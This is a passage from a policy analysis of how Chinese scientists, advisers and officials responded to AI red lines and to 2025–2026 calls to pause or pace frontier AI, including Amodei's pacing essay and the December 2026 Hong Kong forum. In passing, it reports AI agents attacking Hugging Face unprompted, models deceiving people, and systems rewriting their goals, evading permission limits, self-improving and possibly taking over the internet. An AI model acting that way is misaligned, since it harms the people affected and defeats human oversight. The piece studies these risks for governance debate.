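Campaigners took the idea to a much wider public in September 2025 with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. Unlike the Beijing statement, the call left the choice of red lines to governments. Zeng Yi, who had signed at Ditchley, Beijing and Venice, backed it as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He wrote that AI red lines need "unity of knowing and acting", an old phrase from Chinese philosophy.

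The call adds little to what the dialogues show about Beijing. It involved some of the same scientists, and it was easier to sign because it asked for less detail. It did set a deadline for governments to reach an agreement, which can be checked, and they had reached no such agreement by early October 2026. Chinese scientists have also taken positions on broader open letters that demand a complete halt to building superintelligence.

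### Has the language reached official texts?

The closest Chinese match to the Beijing lines is a framework for managing severe AI risks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI and published in July 2025. It sets red lines and earlier warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and deception. Power-seeking is the only one of the five Beijing subjects without its own heading. The laboratory then went further than any of the dialogues by testing 18 advanced models against these limits. Huo Fupeng, an official at the state planning agency, publicly praised the laboratory's broader idea that safety should rise in step with capability, but the framework is still only a guideline for developers.

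Two CAICT staff, Wei and Hu, signed the Shanghai call for verifiable red lines, but CAICT did not ask companies to commit to such red lines. At the conference that followed, it helped update the safety commitments that Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The new version commits companies to preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations. According to Concordia AI, it no longer refers to specific frontier technologies and does not define the risks. Wei and Hu may have argued for more and lost, or may have seen no point in trying.

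State documents now address some of the same subjects as the dialogues but have not adopted their rules. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) warned that advances in frontier AI threaten critical infrastructure, three months after the London signatories gave the same warning. It called for "tiered and category-based management" and for countries to "secure the bottom line of security". In September, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, promised to hold to the same bottom line, as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. Neither text explains what would cross this bottom line, though the term resembles "red line". Beijing also had an obvious reason to worry about cyberattacks in 2026, independent of the London meeting.

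The order of events also makes influence hard to establish. The 2018 initiative at WAIC mentioned machines that improve and replicate themselves five years before the first dialogue, and Li Qiang used the words "red line" at Davos two months before the scientists met in Beijing. Some of the dialogues' ideas may have come from Chinese policy circles. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin claimed that governments, including China's, drew on the dialogues' statements. He helped found the series, so he is well placed to know but also has a reason to believe it was influential.

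Chan's article goes furthest in the other direction, arguing that existential risk is not central to Chinese policymaking and that Chinese leaders and company founders don't warn about it as their American counterparts do. He overstates the case on founders. Zhang Peng, a founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the 2024 Beijing statement, which warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Zhipu is one of the companies whose models Chan calls nearly as powerful as the American ones. His claim about policy is better supported, since none of the documents described here makes the red lines Zhang signed an obligation on his company.

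## Chinese scientists and company heads for and against a slowdown

Some of the Chinese scientists who signed the dialogue statements have also backed a halt in open letters, and one of them, Zeng Yi, has explained his reasons in detail. In December 2026, two senior Chinese advisers argued against a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. The two sides disagree on how fast ordinary AI development should go, but both would restrict systems that go beyond their design.

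### Zeng Yi and the open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had more than 30,000 signatures by February 2026, according to a Fudan University report. Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed within weeks, when he was also a member of China's national committee on AI governance.

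Zeng gave his reasons that May in an interview with Shen (2023) for *Wenhui Daily*, a Shanghai newspaper. He said large models develop so fast that a potential risk can become a real one within weeks. He also said companies were rushing to build them, while few talked about preventing harm. He thought people had started too early and too aggressively, before they were ready for the risks, and that a pause was necessary to deal with some of those first.

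He did not think six months would be enough, but he called it a proposed period worth trying and said that achieving something in that time was much better than making no preparation. He also considered AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

A general pause is the strongest restraint on the scale. The weak point of Zeng's argument is that a pause helps only if developers or governments use the extra time, and a letter can't make them do so. Zeng also gave no condition for ending the pause, although he expected the risks to outlast it.

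A month later Zeng sounded more cautious. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023), which also ran in the *Global Times*, he wrote that the letters were "not aimed at impeding the development of AI" but at finding a path to its "steady and healthy development". Chinese officials talk about development in much the same terms. The wording made his position easier to defend at home, but it is hard to reconcile with a letter that asked laboratories to stop training their best models.

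Zeng's account of the danger also differs from the one most Western signatories would give. He described the familiar long-term danger, in which a superintelligence regards people as people regard ants and competes with them for resources, but he considered a short-term danger more pressing. He argued that present AI only processes information and understands nothing, so it could take a step that threatens human survival without "realizing" it, and people might not notice in time. It could also inflame hostility between people, or kill them through autonomous weapons.

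If the urgent danger is a machine that doesn't understand what it is doing, a pause on bigger models is not the obvious remedy, because existing models have the same lack of understanding. Careful testing and keeping AI away from lethal decisions would help more. Zeng's list of remedies doesn't include a halt. It consists of research, "extreme and stress testing", wider public awareness and a global safety committee open to every country.

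His long-term worry supports a halt much better. According to MIRI, he told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades. If he is right, there is reason to hold back superintelligence for far longer than six months.

Zeng also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Zhang Ya-Qin and an assistant professor, both of Tsinghua, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, a research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime and a research scientist at ByteDance. The statement proposes no measures, so it counts only as general concern. Sam Altman of OpenAI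 and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it and went on building frontier models.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025 with a much narrower target. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", to last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

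This is a pause, because development would stop until those conditions were met. Stuart Russell, who signed the call, disagrees. In the organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description is reasonable for present-day AI, since a company could build anything short of superintelligence without breaking the prohibition.

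The statement sets no measurable threshold for superintelligence and names nobody to judge whether scientists agree. A laboratory could therefore continue by saying that its next model was merely very capable. The condition about public consent would be particularly hard to apply in China, where censors limit what people can say about AI and it would be difficult to tell consent from silence.

At least two eminent Chinese scientists signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Andrew Yao alongside Bengio, Russell and Hinton, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin. The institute also lists a "Peng Zhang" among executives of AI companies. This is probably Zhang Peng of Zhipu, but the institute doesn't give his company and the name is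 common in China. The institute counted about 65,000 signatures soon after the launch, but the total doesn't show how many came from China.

In June 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to MIRI, and called for attention to existential risks. But a year later, in China Daily's *Experts weigh in on AI* (2026), he sounded enthusiastic. He called the use of AI in science the most promising direction for the next three to five years, and listed AI safety among several "exciting" fields, along with quantum AI and "AI for AI".

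"AI for AI" presumably means using AI to improve AI. The red lines Yao signed in Beijing permit this if people take part and approve each step, so he has not contradicted himself. But he finds the field exciting and is not asking for a general slowdown. He seems to want to keep superintelligence off limits while ordinary research continues, a position that a government could accept more easily than the 2023 letter.

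### "Better slow than sorry"

Zeng made the same distinction more explicitly in February 2026, when China Daily published his interview with Peng Fei, a *People's Daily* commentator. He described artificial general intelligence as a tool with "broad application prospects". Superintelligence, he said, would be a "life-like entity" with its own consciousness, whose thoughts people might not be able to follow. Zeng's argument does not depend on superintelligence being conscious, and many safety researchers would say that a system without consciousness could be just as hard to control.

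Zeng argues that developers can deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by attacking their own models, repairing them and testing again, so work on those risks can proceed alongside development. But a superintelligence whose goals differed slightly from human values could do irreversible damage before anyone repaired it, because its abilities would amplify the difference. He doubts that the current method of training models on human feedback will work for such a system. He hopes instead for AI that develops empathy and moral intuition by itself, which he calls an "ideal vision". If nobody knows how to build that yet, his argument implies that people should wait, and he concludes that it is "better to slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety".

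Slowing down "a bit" is a much softer request than a prohibition. Zeng also didn't say who should slow down first. He said that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take global collaboration. He added that countries with advanced AI had a greater obligation to prevent reckless development. China is one of those countries, though he didn't name it in that sentence. He also praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

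The interview has little official authority. A *People's Daily* Commentator article ranks high among Chinese statements, but an interview conducted by one of the paper's commentators does not, and China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own. The editor's note put the word "prohibition" in quotation marks. Still, the interview shows that a scientist could call for slowing superintelligence in the state press, seven months before the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down.

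Zeng sees red lines as a stage on the way to living with advanced AI. His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, contrast passive "risk prevention" with an active effort at "optimizing symbiosis" between people and machines. But according to MIRI, he said on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there was still no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

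### Experts who want a power to halt

Other Chinese experts have argued for the authority to stop dangerous work rather than for an immediate stop. In an essay reported in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems. Strict triggers would limit this power to prevent abuse. Zhou cites scientists' warnings about superintelligence and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later.

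Zhou proposes a conditional halt to both development and release. It would bind only China, though, and he concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025, with contributions from around 40 experts. They proposed international emergency protocols that would suspend risky experiments and halt model deployment once a catastrophic risk was identified. The Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, so the report had a good chance of reaching officials who write rules. But the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concludes that experts, not political leaders, still drive this discussion.

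Beijing has evidently not barred these experts from semi-official roles for signing an open letter. Zeng, Yao and Xue Lan all help to lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders have "credibly claimed" to have the government's support, though the exact relationship is unclear.

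In the same month as the conference report, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, made the best-reasoned case for not slowing down yet. It proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and rated loss of control of general-purpose AI a "medium-low priority". CAICT thought the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

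This is a sensible way for a regulator with limited staff to choose. It works less well for irreversible harms, because by the time they are clearly likely, there may be no time left to prepare. It also requires up-to-date estimates of likelihood. A year after CAICT published its ranking, Chinese experts in Hong Kong were discussing AI systems that help build their successors as something the industry already had to deal with.

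### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

A month after the first pause letter, Li (2023), a researcher at the state think tank China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, wrote in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* that China and other developing countries faced a harder choice than America over a pause. They could learn from the pioneers' mistakes, but they feared being left behind and becoming the "earliest victims of technological substitution". Li thought the letter showed that American society understood the dangers, and he wanted common rules to prevent "vicious competition".

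By late 2026 China had much stronger models, and the call for a slowdown was coming from the heads of the leading American companies. Amodei published an essay on the subject in September, and on 30 November he and Altman each published one. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in training Anthropic's next frontier model. The company wanted to protect the files that contain its models, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Altman wrote that OpenAI had also slowed down, "at a real competitive cost".

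Amodei also proposed laws that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities and would create a US safety body with the power to block unsafe jumps. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reports that one of his five principles for legislation was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Two days later, several of China's best-known AI advisers met at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, hosted by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore as co-hosts. The *South China Morning Post* reported the discussion on 3 December, and other outlets' accounts rely on its report.

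Gao Wen, the laboratory director who once lectured the Politburo on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hinder it "simply because of one concern or another", but should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. He would restrict only systems that can go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to the people calling for a slowdown. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with constant innovation. He also urged mandatory incident reporting.

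Gong's suspicion has some basis. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing depends on keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". Qian quotes this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. A Chinese adviser could fairly conclude that this kind of slowdown is partly a plan to keep China behind. But someone with a vested interest can still be right about a danger, and Zeng, who has no stake in an American company, also wants to slow down. Market forces are also an odd alternative to vested interests, since competing companies have a strong interest in releasing models before their rivals do.

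The aviation comparison is more useful, though it supports more restraint than Gong seems to have intended. Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator certifies it. After a crash, regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type, and China was among the first countries to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. If AI worked this way, companies would need approval to release a model and would have to withdraw it if it proved dangerous. But aviation rules do not stop engineers from designing a bigger aircraft, so the comparison does not support a pause on training.

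It also has a weakness for frontier AI. An aircraft that fails a ground test harms few people, but a sufficiently capable model might cause damage from inside the laboratory, before anyone had certified it. Gong would presumably reply that AI is an engineering product that engineers can contain. This is the main disagreement with Zeng, who thinks superintelligence would stop being a tool.

Gong's call for incident reports came closest to a measure that would bind other countries too. He wanted China and the United States to put their new incident notification mechanism into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report. This is far less than a limit on models, but it would require both governments to give up some secrecy, which nobody else on the panel is reported to have asked of them.

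Yao, Zeng and Xue also advise Beijing, so Faisal oversimplifies by presenting the forum as a split between American laboratories that want to pace AI and Beijing's advisers who want targeted safeguards. The speakers rejected the idea that China should slow down because American executives thought it wise. Their reported remarks don't address a limit that both countries would observe, and the speakers saw room for safety cooperation with Washington.

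### Gao's exception is a narrow red line

Gao's position is usually reported as a refusal, but he allowed an exception for behaviours that should trigger restrictions. That puts the exception at or near a red line on the scale of restraint. It also overlaps with what supporters of a slowdown want, since both sides would worry about a system that rewrites its own goals. Amodei would limit the speed at which AI improves itself, and the Beijing red lines forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human approval.

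Gao's exception is narrower in one respect than the scientists' 2024 Beijing statement, which covers models that help someone design a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack on command. The exception doesn't cover either case, because the model would be doing what its user wanted, within goals that people had given it.

In another respect, Gao's exception could be very wide. Developers learn some of what a large model can do only by testing it after training, so almost every frontier model goes beyond its design in a literal sense. Applied that way, the exception would restrict the development that Gao called paramount. He presumably meant something closer to an agent that evades the limits on its permissions, but a regulator would need to specify that.

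The two readings differ on recursive self-improvement. Under a strict reading of Gao's words, an AI system might be allowed to train a successor with different goals, because it would not have rewritten its own. Yet the panel spent much of its time on this process.

Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion, raised the most serious difficulty when he warned that the companies that make the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, a rule like Gao's would take effect only after a model had crossed those limits. To work earlier, the rule would need warning signs, tests during training and somebody willing to stop a training run when the signs appeared. The Venice dialogue statement, which Xue signed in 2024, describes nearly the same measures.

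Xue did not draw this conclusion in Hong Kong, as far as journalists reported. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish account of the forum, he said that recursive self-improvement had already begun and suggested that stronger monitoring of models might be better than slowing down. Monitoring can warn people of trouble, but unless a warning obliges somebody to stop, Gao's line is only a statement of what would be bad.

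Neither camp can claim to speak for Chinese AI researchers as a group. Only people who agreed with the letters signed them, and the forum's hosts chose the speakers. Logogram likewise picked prominent scientists for its review of Chinese views on AI risk, which shows what influential people think but not how many others agree. In a poll of the American public that the Future of Life Institute commissioned with its 2025 statement, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. A comparable survey in China would need a random sample of researchers and separate questions about a halt by China alone and a halt by everyone, because the people in Hong Kong who rejected one might accept the other.

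### What company heads have said and done

The heads of Chinese AI companies have said much less than their American counterparts, as Sheehan observed. The main exception is Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who signed the Beijing red lines as founder and chief executive, and probably the superintelligence statement. Research staff at SenseTime and ByteDance signed the 2023 extinction statement, but the people who decide what those companies build did not. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, had moved to Tsinghua before he signed any such statement.

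Zhang Peng's signatures would do his company little harm at present. A prohibition that applies only to superintelligence would let Zhipu keep releasing models, and its American rivals would have to stop at the same point. His support still matters, because critics could hold him to his public signature if Zhipu ever came close to superintelligence.

The other Chinese executives may see danger and still have reasons to stay silent. A Chinese executive who called for a slowdown would be contradicting the party's call for faster AI development, whereas an American one can argue with his own government. Investors might also ask why a company that was behind wanted to slow down.

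What the companies do may therefore be better evidence than what their heads say. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, by then renamed Z.ai. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to Concordia AI. So the safeguards on Chinese coding models were still weak a year and a half after Zhang Peng signed a red line on cyberattacks. The ratings that Concordia AI reports don't show which company's models did worst, however.

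By autumn 2026 some companies had become more careful. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September, then curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot AI's Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance in October. These steps affect when people can use a model and what for, but they don't slow the training of the next one, so they fit Gao's view of safety better than Zeng's.

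## Beijing's answer to the September 2026 calls to slow down

Chinese officials had already responded to the idea that the advisers in Hong Kong were reacting to. In September 2026, reporters asked the foreign ministry about a specific plan to slow frontier AI. Its reply is the most direct evidence so far of Beijing's attitude, but the evidence is imperfect because the plan came from the head of an American company and the American president also rejected it.

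### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two would give researchers time to greatly reduce the danger.

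Amodei asked for pacing rather than a pause. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he briefly raised the idea of a global pause but called an agreement on it "unlikely".

Amodei asked American laboratories to each give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", so that the evaluators could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also wanted the frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. The Indian Express' *Anthropic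 co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that companies should start voluntarily, because passing laws takes time.

He wanted governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators and to support coordination between companies, some forms of which are legally difficult. He also wanted the United States and other democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and to take seriously the problem of checking that they comply.

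Amodei wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. But he also called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and wanted democracies to stay as far ahead as possible so that they would be able to slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He also wanted stronger measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

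Like Ding Xuexiang at Davos, Amodei compared AI to driving. In the Chinese version published by etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service, he said he did not want China to step on the accelerator while America was braking.

Amodei's plan is only partly reciprocal. Both countries would slow down and have to prove it, but the chip controls would bind only China, so a Chinese negotiator who accepted everything in the essay would be agreeing to remain behind.

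### Guo Jiakun's two sentences

On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked the foreign ministry about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would put American national security at risk. In Xinhua's Chinese report, spokesman Guo Jiakun's complete reply is two sentences long. He said that AI development concerns the common well-being of humanity, and that all parties should together promote AI that is open, inclusive, beneficial to everyone and used for good. He added that spreading various threat narratives and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance and would be in no party's interest.

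State media reported the exchange in different forms. Yicai, a Shanghai business news outlet, carried state television's version. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) and a short Global Times item each give an English version.

| Version | What the question was about | What Guo condemned | Kind of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, Chinese | The slowdown and the danger of a Chinese lead | "Threat narratives" (威胁叙事) | Vicious (恶性) |
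| State television, Chinese, in Yicai | American companies calling Chinese AI a threat | "Threat narratives" (威胁叙事) | Malicious (恶意) |
| Xinhua, English | The slowdown | "Fear-mongering" | Vicious |
| Global Times, English | The slowdown and the danger of a Chinese lead | "Threat narratives" | Malicious |

Xinhua's English report reads as if Guo had called the proposed slowdown itself fear-mongering, and state television's Chinese report did not mention that anyone had proposed one.

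The Chinese wording fits the second account better. In Chinese diplomatic language, a "threat narrative" is usually a story that casts a country, most often China, as a danger to others. A warning that AI could escape human control does not obviously fit that description. Guo therefore seems to have objected mainly to Amodei's description of China, and the common summary, that Beijing dismissed the slowdown as fear-mongering, overstates what he said in Chinese. Still, Xinhua is state-owned, and NPR printed almost the same English sentence, which suggests that both used one official translation, so Beijing was evidently content for foreigners to hear the broader accusation.

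The two Chinese words for the competition differ less. 恶性 describes competition that harms everyone, such as a price war, while 恶意 implies that a competitor has bad intentions. The text that the Chinese news site Guancha took from the ministry's website uses 恶性, the milder word.

Guo did not discuss the proposal's terms or say whether China would slow down, what it would want in return or how anyone could verify a slowdown. He also did not rule out limits that apply to all. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* also notes that he did not comment directly on the proposals. His silence is only weak evidence that China is willing to slow down, because Xi was due to meet Trump ten days later, with AI on the expected agenda, and a spokesman had good reason not to commit his president to anything. A comment at a briefing is also the foreign ministry's least authoritative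 form of statement.

### The longer answer of 15 September

After the next day's briefing, Bloomberg asked the ministry to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk that people would use AI to make biological weapons. Guo's reply, also in Guancha, appears to be the fullest official response to the American calls.

He began by saying that China had noted the recent remarks from the American AI industry. He then repeated, nearly clause for clause, Xi's sentence from Shanghai in July about the speed of AI, the degree of regulation and measures against loss of control. Because the ministry raised loss of control in its own answer, it is unlikely to regard every warning about it as fear-mongering.

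Guo added that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, takes the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI very seriously and works to prevent misuse. As evidence he cited version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had published the day before. Mint, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the framework warns of more sophisticated cyberattacks and stresses the need to monitor whether AI could exceed people's expectations and their ability to control it. Work on the framework must have begun long before Amodei's essay, so it doesn't count as a response to him. Guo gave no assessment of biological weapons, the subject of half of Bloomberg's question.

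The rest of Guo's answer was about who should decide. He said that all countries should take part in forming a global framework with broad consensus, and that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone. He called the UN the "main channel". Xi had replaced that phrase with the weaker "important role" in July.

Guo's remark about individual countries and companies is the nearest he came to a position on Amodei's plan. Amodei wanted companies to act first, then democracies, with China joining later if possible, and Guo rejected that order. His words could mean that China would accept rules that everybody had helped to write. But waiting for the whole world to agree would postpone any limit for years, and Guo proposed no specific rule. He also borrowed Xi's sentence from July, which suggests that the ministry was repeating established language. The leadership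 had probably not considered the proposal on its merits in three days.

### The Global Times and the charge of containment

The *Global Times* responded earlier and much more harshly. In an editorial on 13 September, it called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector, full of provisions meant to contain China. According to Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the paper claimed that Amodei's true agenda was to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance. Forbes BiH reports that the editorial also said America would first choke China's development to widen the gap, and only then offer conditional talks about slowing down.

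The newspaper is right that Amodei asked for tighter controls and a larger lead, and he said why. Its claim that he wanted to exclude China from governance is weaker, because the last of his three steps is coordination with governments like China's. He also wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so the sequence is the newspaper's inference. The quoted passages don't address his reasons for worrying about AI, which were the attack on Hugging Face and the speed of self-improvement.

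Yet the editorial did not deny the danger. It argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". This argument for including China is compatible with a shared limit, though the newspaper did not propose one.

The next day it published a longer report with comments from three Chinese researchers, which Stan quotes or paraphrases. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of a research institute in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as the technology that will determine national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". His point explains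 why Beijing might treat a chief executive's essay as American policy.

Whether the Chinese government did so is less clear than Stan suggests. She reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America sought "technological hegemony in AI". KPBS instead connects the ministry's criticism to a warning that the FBI and two other American agencies had issued the week before, accusing Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. The ministry called those claims groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. Both accounts may be right, but an accusation against "the US" is a more natural response to a warning from federal agencies than to a blog post.

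The *Global Times* is a state-run newspaper, but its editorials are not government statements. Guo's comments were much milder. He did not use the terms "containment" or "Cold War", and his written answer did not mention export controls.

### Did Chen Yixin answer the essay?

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in *China Cyberspace* the same weekend. He outranks Guo, a foreign ministry spokesman, so his article would count for more than Guo's remarks if it were Beijing's reply to Amodei. The Insider, a Russian outlet relaying *The Washington Post*, presents it as a reply, writing that Chen directly linked the slowdown initiative to American restrictions on chips and software.

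The passage it quotes doesn't support this. Chen wrote that some countries exploit their accumulated advantages in AI and, under cover of "protecting national security", severely restrict other states' access to advanced technology. He called AI the main field of technological competition and a new arena of rivalry between great powers. The passage doesn't mention Amodei or a slowdown, and Beijing had been making the same complaint since at least Xi's 2023 initiative.

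The timing also suggests coincidence. Amodei published on Saturday, and Chen's article was on social media by Sunday. A minister's essay for an official magazine normally takes longer than a day to write and clear. Somebody may have chosen that Sunday to post it, but the text was almost certainly finished before Amodei's appeared.

Chen's article still matters to the debate over limits because he described American AI as a danger to China. According to KPBS, he cited the abilities of systems from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. He saw serious risks to China's critical infrastructure and warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten the country's political and ideological security. This last fear is about the party's hold on power and has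 little to do with AI escaping human control.

Chen, the head of China's intelligence service, has a reason to want a slowdown in American laboratories, because it would presumably ease some of his worries about hacking. But he also complains about restricted access, and Amodei wanted to keep the controls that restrict it.

### Suspicion on both sides

Several outside observers think Beijing saw the proposal as a bid for American advantage. According to The Insider, the *Post* found this view in China's state and nationalist media, which treated talk of a slowdown as part of a wider American effort to harm the Chinese industry. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. If America wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly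 does that cooperation look like?"

Bloomberg, as relayed by Mint, puts less weight on the chip controls. It expects China to continue with its own approach because the government sees AI as a source of growth and national power, and because senior executives there have generally not asked for a slowdown. If that is right, Beijing's answer would have been much the same without the chip controls in the plan. The September exchanges don't show whether it is right, because nobody offered Beijing a plan without them.

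The essay's tone may itself have done some damage. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, Falcucci says it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He would start from what both sides stand to lose, as the Cold War talks on strategic arms did. Following his advice would have removed the part of the essay that Guo most clearly objected to, but not the export controls.

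Washington was also reluctant to slow down. On 13 September Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that "whoever wins AI wins", although he accepted that some guardrails were possible. The next day he called the campaign against AI a "SICK conspiracy" and warned that slowing down could let China overtake the United States. According to Mint, he also called the safety concerns a "hoax". Leavy (2026) defended Trump's position in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

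The *Global Times* thought the plan would hold China back because it would tighten chip controls, while Trump and Leavy thought it would help China catch up because it would slow American laboratories. Amodei needed the controls to make a slowdown safe for America, since he told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well. But the same controls, meant to reassure Washington, gave Beijing its best argument for refusing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, concludes that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and he would use the threat of trade restrictions to bring about a mutual one.

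Trump's position also limits what Guo's response reveals about Beijing's willingness to slow down. No American official had offered China a slowdown, and Trump had called the idea harmful to the United States, so Beijing could not have accepted a reciprocal limit. At most, its answer shows how it responds to a private American proposal to slow down while keeping controls on chips.

### From the summit to November

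The leaders' meeting in late September made AI safety a subject of official talks and produced an arrangement for reporting incidents between the two countries. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei applauded this, but he described his plan for China as coordination on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. The new essay gave Chinese critics who had read the September essay as a strategy for staying ahead no reason to change their minds.

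In November, Guo announced that China had ratified the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. This fits what he insisted on in September, that no small group of countries or companies should make the rules, but it added nothing about the pace of development. The reaction to Amodei's renewed proposal came instead from the advisers who met in Hong Kong at the start of December, none of whom spoke for the foreign ministry.

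## Limits China imposes on AI at home

Guo Jiakun cited China's domestic work on AI safety as evidence that Beijing takes the risks seriously. Domestic rules are better evidence than speeches because Chinese companies have to spend time and money complying with them, and China restricts AI products more than most countries do. But its binding rules mostly apply when a product reaches the public, so few of them apply to a company that trains a more powerful model and keeps it in-house.

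### How a chatbot gets approved

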